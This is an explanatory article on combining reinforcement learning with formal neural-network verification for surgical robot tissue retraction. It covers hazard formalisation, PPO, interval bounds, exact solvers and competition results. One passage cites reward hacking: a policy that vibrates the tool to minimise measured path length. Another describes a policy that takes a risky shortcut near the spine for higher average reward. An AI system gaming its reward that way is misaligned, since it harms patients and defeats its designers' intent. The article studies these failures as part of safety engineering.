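# Reinforcement learning with formal verification for safe control of surgical robots

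## The surgical task, the learned controller and the meaning of a formal guarantee

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a surgical robot's controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Formal verification checks mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, including untested inputs. Researchers combine the two because a controller can receive a high reward and still, on rare occasions, do something that would injure a patient. The main surgical task in this work is tissue retraction, which means grasping and lifting tissue to expose what lies beneath it.

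### Tissue retraction and its hazards

When a surgeon removes a tumour from a kidney, someone has to lift the layer of fat covering the organ and hold it out of the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) describes how this is done with the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot. The system in the paper has three instrument arms, which the surgeon drives from a console with two hand controllers. Because the surgeon cannot drive all three arms at once, either the surgeon switches to the third arm, retracts the tissue and switches back, or an assistant holds the tissue with a separate instrument and has to coordinate with the surgeon.

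Retraction recurs in several phases of an operation and takes considerable time. Pore and colleagues argue that constantly switching between tasks adds to the surgeon's mental load and raises the risk of tissue damage, so a robot that retracted tissue automatically would free the surgeon for the parts of the operation that need judgement. Earlier attempts at automation relied on motion sequences that engineers designed by hand, which is difficult for soft tissue because it deforms as the robot pulls on it and differs between patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (Qian and Ren, 2023) gives this variability as the main reason for turning to learning methods, which do not need an explicit model of the tissue.

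The instrument can collide with the ribs, the spinal column or a neighbouring organ, the gripper can pull tissue until it tears, and the tip can perforate an organ or a vessel. The systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) counts perforation during trial-and-error exploration among the leading failures of RL without safety constraints. It puts the clinically relevant force for grasping and retraction at 2 to 5 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 to 500 grams. A rule against collisions is easier to write than one against tears, because collisions depend mostly on where the instrument is, while tears depend on the state of the tissue, which the robot may have no means of measuring.

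A robot that retracts tissue unaided would rank higher than most current devices on the scale of surgical autonomy, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1 the robot only assists a surgeon who stays in control. At Level 2 it carries out a defined task by itself. For example, the AquaBeam system removes prostate tissue according to a plan the surgeon has drawn up. At Level 3 the robot can also propose how to do the task, and a human approves the proposal. Shahid and colleagues cite a count of 49 surgical robots the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3, and no device at Level 4 or 5 had reached the clinic. Research on soft tissue mostly aims at Levels 2 and 3.

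### How the controller learns

The learned controller, called a policy, is a function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. In this field the function is usually a neural network. For retraction, the observation might consist of the positions of the end effector (the tip of the instrument) and the target, and whether the gripper is open or closed. The action might be a small step in some direction. After each action the environment changes, the policy receives a reward, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out, which completes one episode.

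In the standard formulation, which Qian and Ren set out with surgical examples, the environment has a set of states, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state once the robot has acted. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The policy often does not observe the full state. For example, an ultrasound robot has to infer the position of its probe from the image. This is called partial observation, and it is normal inside the body.

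The main surgical verification studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO alternates between running the current policy for a batch of steps and updating the network's weights. For each action in the batch, it estimates an advantage A, which measures how much better the result was than the policy's average result from the same situation. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

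Those estimates are noisy, and one large change in response to a bad estimate can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore takes away the incentive to move far in a single update. Write ρ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

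where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Pore and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If the old policy moved left with probability 0.30 and the move turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing in that update by raising the probability above 0.36. The limit applies to how fast the policy changes. It does nothing to stop the policy from settling on a movement towards the spine.

Learning a policy by reinforcement takes many attempts. The retraction policies of Pore and colleagues needed about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps, or 1.6 million steps, and an untrained policy acts almost at random. This would be unacceptable inside a patient, and ethical, legal and economic constraints also rule it out on animals and expensive hardware, so training takes place in simulation. Shahid and colleagues describe simulation platforms that run 4,096 to 8,000 copies of a surgical scene in parallel on one graphics card,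 which has cut training times from weeks to hours. However, the policy learns to handle the simulator's tissue, which behaves more simply than a patient's.

### Why high average reward can leave harmful actions in place

The objective above is an average, so a policy can score well on it despite a rare disaster. In an invented example, a careful policy earns 10 points in every episode. A second policy takes a shortcut close to the spinal column and earns 10.5 points in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but in the remaining one it hits the spine and scores −100. The second policy's average is about 10.39, so an algorithm that maximises expected reward will select it over the careful one.

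Raising the collision penalty above about 490 points would make the careful policy score higher in this example. But the right penalty depends on how often the collision would happen, which nobody knows in advance. The penalty also has no effect on learning until a collision occurs in training. If it happens once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 100 episodes will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. Shahid and colleagues note that early surgical RL relied entirely on penalties of this kind, which gave no formal guarantee and were sensitive to how the designer scaled the reward.

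A reward function may also fail to express what the surgeon wants, which can lead to reward hacking. The review gives the example of a policy that vibrates the tool because this minimises the measured path length. Even a well-chosen reward shapes the network's behaviour only in the situations that occur during training, and Pore and colleagues warn that such networks can behave unexpectedly on inputs outside the training range.

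### Testing and proof

Suppose a team runs a trained policy for 1,000 episodes and sees no collisions. If each episode independently has probability p of a collision, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003. The team can then state with 95% confidence that the policy collides in fewer than about 3 episodes per 1,000. That bound is useful, but not very reassuring for a task that surgeons perform many times a day. To lower it to one in a million, the team would need about three million episodes without a collision.

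The bound also holds only under the conditions of the test, with the same anatomy, tissue and spread of starting positions. Pore and colleagues found inputs on which their policy broke its safety limits, in a region that 1,000 ordinary episodes rarely entered. Testing every possible input is also impractical. For a policy with seven continuous inputs, trying only 100 values of each gives 10^14 combinations. Checking them at a million a second would take about three years, and inputs between the grid points would still be untested.

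A proof starts from a safety property, a precise statement of what the policy must or must not do for a given set of inputs. For example, whenever the end effector is within 2 millimetres of the left edge of the permitted workspace, the policy must not output a command to move left. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and checks whole ranges of inputs at once. This is possible because a trained network, though hard to interpret, is a fixed function made of known arithmetic steps, so the verifier can calculate limits on what those steps produce.

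The verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample (a concrete input on which the policy breaks the property), or stop without an answer. A counterexample might be an input that the robot never reaches in practice, but it still gives the engineers a specific case to examine.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete. They calculate a range that is certain to contain all the network's outputs, and return "unknown" when that range is too wide to settle the property. Exact verification is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst cases. Soundness matters more than completeness in surgery,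 because a false "proved" may persuade engineers to drop a safeguard they needed, whereas an "unknown" delays their work. Testing can find counterexamples but cannot prove a property over a continuous range of inputs.

A proof covers only the property as written. A policy can obey the rule about the left edge on every input and still tear the fat, because the rule does not limit force. The proof also covers only the network. If the camera's estimate of the instrument's position is off by 3 millimetres, the instrument may hit the spine even though the theorem is true. Trials on a physical robot are still necessary because they test the camera, the mechanics and the tissue together.

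### State of the field

Formal methods are still rare in surgical RL. In an August 2026 review of 220 studies, Shahid and colleagues found that explicit safety-constrained methods, formal verification and evaluation in line with regulatory requirements appeared in fewer than 3% of applied studies. They estimated that 65 to 70% of the work had not gone beyond simulation and that 3 to 5% had reached live animals. They found no report of an RL policy operating autonomously in a living human, and no RL-derived system has FDA clearance for autonomous execution.

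The review describes these percentages as indicative estimates, and they do not come from a systematic count. It also gives 220 as the number of included studies in one place and as the total number of cited references in another. Its database searches ended in May 2025, and a few papers from early 2026 were added later. Still, the true share of studies with formal safety methods could be three times the estimate and remain below a tenth.

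*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the leading demonstration of autonomous soft-tissue surgery, uses imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations, and has no formal guarantee. The paper reports success in the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders tested, outside the body and without human intervention. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 episodes, eight successes in eight attempts rule out only failure rates above about 31% at 95% confidence.

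Learned policies have since been run on living tissue. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy for removing the appendix, also learned from human demonstrations, that ran on live animals. It cites earlier work in which policies trained in simulators performed assistive subtasks in vivo. For their bench experiments, the researchers tested 31 candidate designs in a physics simulator and chose among them by how many stages of the task each completed.

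## Writing a surgical hazard as a property that can be checked

Before a verifier can check an instruction such as "do not hit the spine", someone has to turn it into a statement about numbers that the robot can measure or calculate. Each choice made in doing so affects how useful a later proof is.

### From a hazard to a formula

Engineers first specify which contacts count as hazardous. Pore and colleagues chose collisions with hard structures such as the ribs and the spinal column, because these can have severe consequences. They ignored contact with the soft tissue around the tumour, which a retracting instrument has to touch.

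The retraction policy receives the gripper state, the positions of the tool and its target, and the distance between them, but not the distance to the spine. Pore and colleagues therefore assumed that preoperative data show where the organs are, and marked out a region in which the instrument would not hit them. They then replaced "do not hit the spine" with "keep the end effector inside this region". This substitution works only if the region leaves enough room for the shaft behind the tip and the anatomy stays where it was in the preoperative data.

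The engineers then set bounds. A separate limit on each axis defines a box, but the workspace that Pore and colleagues drew for the approach to the tumour is a cylinder. A square around a circle of radius r extends to 1.41r from the centre at its corners, so a tool could be well outside the cylinder without breaking any limit. The safe choice is the largest square that fits inside the circle, though it leaves the policy 36% less area to work in.

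Finally, the engineers state what the policy must or must not do at the bounds, such as not moving left near the left edge. Pore and colleagues wrote eleven properties of this kind, covering the approach and the lifting of the tissue.

A set of properties can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a robot that never moves will never hit the spine, but it can't expose the tumour. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) describes the same problem in driving, where the only actions that pass the check may be trivial ones, such as standing still at a junction, unless engineers specify collision avoidance tightly. She calls formalising safety "often tedious", even when people understand intuitively what they want.

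### Position, force, visibility and order

Properties for tissue retraction fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what the robot has to know.

| Kind of property | Example | What the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace limit | The tip stays to the right of a given plane | Position of the tip |
| Force limit | The force on the tissue stays below 0.5 newtons | Force at the tissue, measured or estimated |
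| Visibility limit | The camera sees at least 80% of the target area | Camera image or shape of the tissue |
| Ordered steps | The robot does not pull before it has grasped | What has happened so far in the task |

A surgical robot can calculate the position of its tip from its joint angles, but it generally gives no force feedback. In *Autonomous tissue retraction with a biomechanically informed logic based framework*, Meli, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) estimated the force by running a physical simulation of the tissue alongside the task, and set the force limit at 0.5 newtons.

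The right force limit is hard to determine. For a later version of the same system, Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues, in *Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery*, simulated 425 retractions without a force limit, covering every combination of 17 tissue arrangements and 25 grasping points. They doubled the median force of 0.15 newtons to get a limit of 0.3. This procedure identifies forces that are unusual for the set-up but does not measure the force at which tissue tears, so a proof that the force stays below 0.3 newtons would not prove that the tissue stays intact. Both limits are far below the 2 to 5 newtons that Shahid and colleagues give as the clinical range, but the figures are not directly comparable because Meli and colleagues limited the largest force at any single point of the simulated tissue.

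"Visible" also needs a definition, and the two systems use different ones. Meli and colleagues took all tissue points within 10 millimetres of the target at the start, and counted the target as visible once more than 70% of them had moved further than 10 millimetres away. This definition doesn't use the camera image, so it would count a target as visible even if the instrument blocked the view. Tagliabue and colleagues required at least 80% of the target's surface to be visible in the surgical camera's image, which they measured on the robot by counting pixels. Their definition is closer to what the surgeon needs, but it depends on the software recognising the target in the image.

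Rules about order need a language that can refer to time. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule about grasping, for example, becomes

$$\neg\,\text{pull}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{grasped}$$

where ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until". The robot does not pull until it has grasped the tissue, and at some point it does grasp it. The same input can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what came before, so a policy that sees only the present position cannot follow such a rule unless one of its inputs records the progress of the task. The gripper state serves this purpose in the policy of Pore and colleagues.

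Temporal logic also distinguishes safety from progress. A recording up to the moment of violation is enough to show that a run broke the rule "the force is always below the limit". No finite recording can refute "the tumour eventually becomes visible", because the robot might still succeed later. Adding a deadline solves this, since "the tumour is visible after 60 seconds" is true or false once the minute is over, and it is usually easier to verify.

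### The input-output form for a neural network

For a trained network, a property has to refer to the network's inputs and outputs. Call the inputs x₀ to xₙ and the outputs y₀, y₁ and so on. Pore and colleagues start from a form already in use for network verification:

$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0]\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ x_n \in [a_n, b_n]\ \Rightarrow\ y_j \in [c, d]$$

This means that if every input lies in its stated range, the output y_j lies between c and d. The form suits a network whose output is a physical quantity, such as a speed. The retraction policy instead produces one score per action, and the robot normally takes the action with the highest score. The size of a single score matters little here, so Pore and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with a comparison:

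$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0]\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ x_n \in [a_n, b_n]\ \Rightarrow\ y_{\text{unsafe}} < y_{\text{other}}$$

An unsafe action never has the highest score if some other action always scores higher. Suppose a workspace is 100 millimetres wide and the network receives positions on a scale from 0 to 1. To rule out leftward moves within half a millimetre of the left edge, the engineers limit the horizontal position to the range 0 to 0.005, let the other inputs take any value the robot might encounter, and require that "left" score lower than "right".

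This requirement is stricter than necessary. At the edge, the policy might score "stay still" highest in the upper half of the workspace and "move right" highest in the lower half. It would never choose "left", but the property could still fail because neither of the other actions would outscore "left" everywhere. The exact condition is that, at each point, "left" scores lower than the best of the other actions.

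The comparison also assumes that the robot takes the highest-scoring action. PPO trains a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "left" has a probability of 0.3 and "right" 0.6, the inequality holds, but a robot that samples this way will still move left three times in ten. The guarantee applies only if the engineers switch off the random sampling after training.

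The ranges also vary independently, even though the policy's distance input is calculated from the two positions it receives. A box of ranges therefore contains impossible combinations, such as a tool exactly on its target but 50 millimetres away from it. A proof over the whole box is still valid because the box includes all the real combinations. But a counterexample may be one of the impossible ones, so engineers should check whether its inputs are consistent before they retrain the policy.

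### From one decision to a whole run

The formula covers a single decision, not where the action takes the tool or what the policy does next, and a badly chosen range can make it useless. Suppose the engineers prove that the policy never moves left within 0.2 millimetres of the limit. A tool 0.3 millimetres away can still move 0.5 millimetres left in one step and end up 0.2 millimetres outside, without the policy ever making a decision in the range they checked.

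The following illustration shows when a property of single decisions does keep the tool inside for good. Let x be the distance in millimetres from the tool to the limit, with positive values on the safe side. In each step the tool moves 0.5 millimetres in some direction or stays still, as in the policy of Pore and colleagues. Assume for now that the motion and the position reading are exact. Suppose a verifier has proved that the policy never moves outward when x is between 0 and 0.5. If the tool is inside the limit at step t, there are two cases:

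$$x_t \ge 0.5:\quad x_{t+1} \ge x_t - 0.5 \ge 0$$

$$0 \le x_t < 0.5:\quad x_{t+1} \ge x_t \ge 0$$

In the first case the tool has room for any move, and in the second the policy does not move it outward, so in both cases the tool is still inside at step t + 1. The same argument applies at every step, so by induction a tool that starts inside stays inside. Control engineers call a region with this property an invariant set.

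The argument works only if the property holds for every value the other inputs can take during the run. If the engineers checked the left limit only for heights between 0 and 50 millimetres, that check protects the tool only while another property keeps the height in that range. The limits of a box therefore depend on one another, and if one is violated, the others may no longer hold. Pore and colleagues set no upper height limit for the approach phase because there are no obstacles in that direction. An induction for that phase would have to cover the other limits at every height the tool can reach.

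If the position reading can be wrong by up to e millimetres, a tool that is really 0.4 millimetres from the limit may appear to be 0.4 + e away. To cover every case in which the true distance is below 0.5, the policy must not move outward at any reading below 0.5 + e, so the checked layer inside the limit has to be 0.5 + e millimetres thick. The range should also extend to readings of −e, because a tool just inside the limit may appear to be outside it.

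With an error of 3 millimetres, the layer grows from 0.5 to 3.5 millimetres. If the readings are 3 millimetres too low, the policy stops approaching when the tool is still 6 to 6.5 millimetres from the limit. A tumour in that strip would be out of reach, so poor sensing reduces the robot's working space even when the proof succeeds.

The tool may also drift, for instance because stretched tissue pulls on it. If readings are exact again but the tool can slip outward by up to 0.2 millimetres in every step, whatever the policy does, then forbidding outward moves is no longer enough. A tool that stays still 0.1 millimetres from the limit may be outside after one step. The engineers now need one property that forbids outward moves within 0.7 millimetres of the limit and another that requires an inward move within 0.2 millimetres of it. An inward step moves the tool 0.5 millimetres away from the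 limit and drift moves it back by at most 0.2, so the tool stays inside.

"Must move inward" is a stronger requirement on the network, because the inward action has to score higher than every other action. Two such requirements can conflict in a corner, where a robot that moves along only one axis per step cannot retreat from both walls at once, so it would have to start retreating earlier. If the drift can exceed 0.5 millimetres per step, the policy cannot guarantee anything at the limit, because even its best move may leave the tool further out.

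### Puncturing as a hybrid automaton

The induction above relies on a very simple model of the tool's motion. Researchers in surgical robotics had built more detailed models a decade earlier to verify hand-written plans and controllers. *Formal Verification of Plans* (Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues, 2011) studied puncturing, in which a robot brings a needle to the patient and inserts it.

They described the system as a hybrid automaton, which combines a few modes with equations for continuous motion in each mode. In *Robot Challenges* (2011), an editorial introducing the study, van de Molengraft, Beetz and Fukuda give the example of a car with the modes accelerate, brake, reverse and stopped, each with its own equation for speed. For the surgical robot, one mode might be free motion towards the patient and another contact with the skin.

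Muradore and colleagues wrote two requirements. The first is that the force on the patient must always stay below a threshold, except during the puncture. The second is that the robot must have stopped with the needle inside the target region by the end of the time allowed for the task. This second requirement is about success, and they added the time limit because the requirement can be very hard to verify without one.

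To check such requirements, a program computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. If all these states satisfy the requirement, so does every possible run. No algorithm can compute this set exactly for all hybrid automata, so Ariadne, the program the researchers used, computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set is safe, so is the system. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as with a network verifier that is sound but not complete. Ariadne can then try to prove that the system is unsafe by computing a second set, whose points all lie within a known distance of a reachable state. If any of these points is further than that distance from the safe region, the system violates the requirement. Finer calculations settle more cases, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of refinements.

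The worked example used a reduced model with two modes, a slow approach and contact with the patient. The robot follows a planned path for 5 seconds, and a second control loop limits the force once contact begins. The patient's surface lies within a distance δ of its expected position, and the automaton may switch to the contact mode anywhere in that range. The researchers looked for the largest δ that met the requirement that the robot be in contact, at the right angle and height, after 5 seconds. They first tested the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.06. If Ariadne proved the requirement there, they continued with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half.

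The answer is a tolerance a surgical team could use, since it indicates how accurately they have to locate the patient before the plan is safe to run. The weakness is the model of the body, which treats tissue as a spring of fixed stiffness. That is a reasonable approximation for a brief touch on the skin but a poor one for a sheet of fat that folds and stretches.

Later studies extended the approach. Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis*, used Ariadne to examine how the controller's settings and measurement errors affect the safety of puncturing. The same team compared several reachability programs on the task in *Formal Verification Applied to Robotic Surgery* (2015). Geraldes, Geretti and colleagues (2018), in *Formal verification of medical CPS*, modelled a robot that cuts tissue with a laser and checked its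 effectiveness as well as its safety. *Using the mutual exclusion protocol for safety* modelled two surgical robots that share a workspace and must not occupy it at the same time. All these systems have a controller or protocol that engineers can write down as modes and equations, whereas a trained policy uses a neural network with thousands of weights instead.

### Tissue retraction by logical rules

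For retraction, Meli and colleagues wrote the surgical knowledge as rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for plans that satisfy every rule. The robot has five actions: reach a point, grasp, release, pull up and move sideways. Rules define what each action requires and what it changes. One rule excludes any plan in which an arm pulls upward while the force at that arm is over the limit. Another makes the solver favor grasping points far from where the tissue is attached to its surroundings, because pulling near an attachment is more likely to tear it.

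The researchers tested the system on a simulated sheet of tissue measuring 100 by 120 by 5 millimetres, in 100 random arrangements. In 36 of them, the force reached the limit of 0.5 newtons during the pull, and the robot switched to moving the tissue sideways. When they repeated the runs without the preference for distant grasping points, the robot had to change its plan in 46. Across all these runs, the robot exposed 97% of the target on average, by the distance-based definition of visibility. In a further 100 runs with no force limit, the peak force averaged 1.25 newtons and reached 8.5 newtons in one run.

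Meli and colleagues write that a logic-based approach formally guarantees that the robot respects the specifications in its rules. This is true of the plan, but the force rule does not keep the force below its limit of 0.5 newtons, because the system stops pulling only after the simulated force has passed that limit. When the robot grasped close to an attachment, the force exceeded the limit immediately. A rule that kept the force below the limit at all times would have to take effect earlier, just as the checked layer in the induction begins before the edge of the workspace.

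Planning also takes time. The solver needed about 1.5 seconds with 49 candidate grasping points and about 10 seconds with 100. This is acceptable for choosing the next action but much too slow for correcting a movement under way. The movements themselves were predefined straight-line motions that the rules did not cover.

The force estimate comes from a simulation, so it is only as accurate as the simulated tissue. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore monitored the difference between the simulated surface and the one measured by a depth camera. If the typical gap between the two grows by more than 2 millimetres from its value before the grasp, the robot halves its speed. Above 4 millimetres it stops and makes a new plan, and above 6 millimetres it hands control to a human. They chose the three thresholds by experiment. They tested the system in simulation and on silicone tissue with the da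 Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a surgical robot for research, and report a higher success rate than the earlier system.

At the two lower warning levels, the system also corrects its simulation by re-estimating where the tissue is attached. A neural network makes this estimate, which the framework does not formally check. If the network misses an attachment, the solver can produce a plan that satisfies every rule but still pulls on the part of the tissue most likely to tear.

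## How a verifier proves or refutes a property of a neural network

To prove that "left" scores lower than "right" for every input in a box of ranges, a verifier follows the calculations inside the network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results and a constant. In the most common type of network it then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

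$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

### Bounding the scores layer by layer

The simplest verifiers do the network's arithmetic with ranges instead of single numbers. Pore and colleagues used this method, interval propagation, on their retraction policy. The verifier starts with a range for each input, calculates a range for every neuron in the first layer, and uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's, up to the action scores.

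Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 and then applies a ReLU, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2. The sum is largest when a is 1 and b is 0, which gives 3, and smallest when a is 0 and b is 2, which gives −5. The range is therefore [−5, 3] before the ReLU and [0, 3] after it.

No input in the box can produce a value outside these ranges, so the method is sound. However, the ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the calculation treats neurons as independent even though they all depend on the same inputs. Suppose that x is a single input between 0 and 1, that the safe action always scores y₀ = 1.6, and that the unsafe action scores

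$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives the range [0, 2] for y₁. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and 0 at once. The true value of y₁ is 1 for every x in the input range.

### Deciding and splitting

Write [a, b] for the calculated range of the unsafe action's score and [c, d] for that of the other action. The verifier compares the two ranges:

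- If b < c, the unsafe action scores lower on every input in the box, and the property holds there.
- If a > d, the unsafe action scores higher on every input in the box, and the property fails there.
- Otherwise the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

In the example, b is 2 and c is 1.6, so the first attempt neither proves nor refutes the property. On the half from 0 to 0.5, the first term of y₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and the second in [0.5, 1], so their sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same range. Since 1.5 is below 1.6, the verifier has proved the property on both halves, and therefore on the whole interval.

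The closer the two scores are, the more splitting a proof takes. With k equal pieces, the range of y₁ on each piece runs from 1 − 1/k to 1 + 1/k. If y₀ were 1.1, repeated halving would need 16 pieces, and if it were 1.01, it would need 128. If y₀ were exactly 1, the property would be false, because 1 is not less than 1. Splitting would never show this, but running the network on any single input would refute the property. Many verifiers therefore also search directly for a counterexample, often before they attempt a proof.

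The score ranges of two actions can overlap even when both ranges are exact. If the unsafe action scores x and the other scores x + 0.5, then for x in [0, 1] their ranges are [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], although the gap between the scores is always 0.5. Pore and colleagues handle this by splitting further. A verifier can also calculate the range of the difference between the scores, in which x cancels out and leaves exactly 0.5.

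Splitting takes far more computation when the network has many inputs. Halving each of seven inputs once gives 128 boxes, and halving each of them five times gives about 34 billion. A verifier doesn't have to split boxes it has already settled, but the growth is still steep. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) reduces each endoscope image to a four-by-four grid of brightness values, partly because verification scales badly with input size. Even with 16 inputs, halving each one once would produce 65,536 boxes.

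More recent verifiers need fewer splits because they calculate tighter bounds. For each neuron, they keep two linear functions of the inputs, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. In the example, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so both leave their input unchanged. The sum is x + (1 − x) = 1, so the proof needs no split.

If the input z of a ReLU can have either sign, no single straight line matches its output. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The verifier can then use the upper bound

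$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

and, as a lower bound, a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If these bounds are too loose, it can split on the neuron and treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a straight line again. This is often more practical than splitting on inputs when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

### Exact solvers and why they can be slow

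An exact solver verifies a property by searching for a counterexample. It writes the whole network as a set of equations and adds the permitted input ranges and the opposite of the property, such as "left scores at least as high as right". If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these constraints, they are a counterexample, and it reports SAT, for "satisfiable". If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property and reports UNSAT.

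*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known early solver of this kind. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly because the function is not linear. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output and repairs them as the search proceeds (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough.

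For the earlier example, the solver looks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y₁ at least 1.6. With both ReLUs active, y₁ is x + (1 − x) = 1, which is too small. The first ReLU can be inactive only at x = 0 and the second only at x = 1, and y₁ is 1 at both points. The two ReLUs cannot both be inactive. None of the four cases gives a counterexample, so the property holds.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have 300 ReLUs each, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex rules out most of these without examining each one. They report that this allowed it to handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

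Later solvers cut the search further. NeuralSAT, for example, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of active and inactive neurons leads to a contradiction, it records the reason to avoid exploring the same conflict again. Other tools encode each ReLU using a variable that is 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver.

None of these techniques makes verification fast in the worst case, because a neural network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every such puzzle would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

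To turn the puzzle into a network, let each input stand for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron per clause computes ReLU(1 − the number of true terms), which is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. Inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so a second output adds up, over all variables,

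$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

For x between 0 and 1, this is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Some input therefore makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Finding a counterexample is the hard part, since anyone can check one quickly by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists may take as much work as the original proof. Trained control networks are usually much easier to verify than networks constructed to be hard, so the practical limits of verification have to be found by experiment.

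### What verifiers can handle

The main evidence comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 regular track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of these problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The tool combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics cards.

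Verifiers now solve the ACAS Xu problems much faster than they once did. In the original work, the 186 problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and one of them, PyRAT, took under three seconds on dozens. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while the retraction policy has seven continuous inputs and the gripper state. Current verifiers can probably handle a surgical policy of this kind, though the result would depend on the property and the size of the network.

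A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 123 of 200 problems on image transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Transformers combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound, and the problem designers had removed the easiest cases. In another set, which the designers deliberately filled with hard problems, the tool settled 38 of 60.

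Even small control problems can be hard to verify. In one set, the verifier must determine whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, and the network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Two tools settled all 80 problems, but no other tool settled more than nine. In a different set, the network contains the controller, a model of the system's motion and a learned safety certificate, and the verifier must show that the system never leaves the safe set. This puts the previous section's induction over steps in a form that a verifier can check directly. Three tools settled all 12 of these problems, which had two to six state variables.

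Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. However, the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to reveal a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

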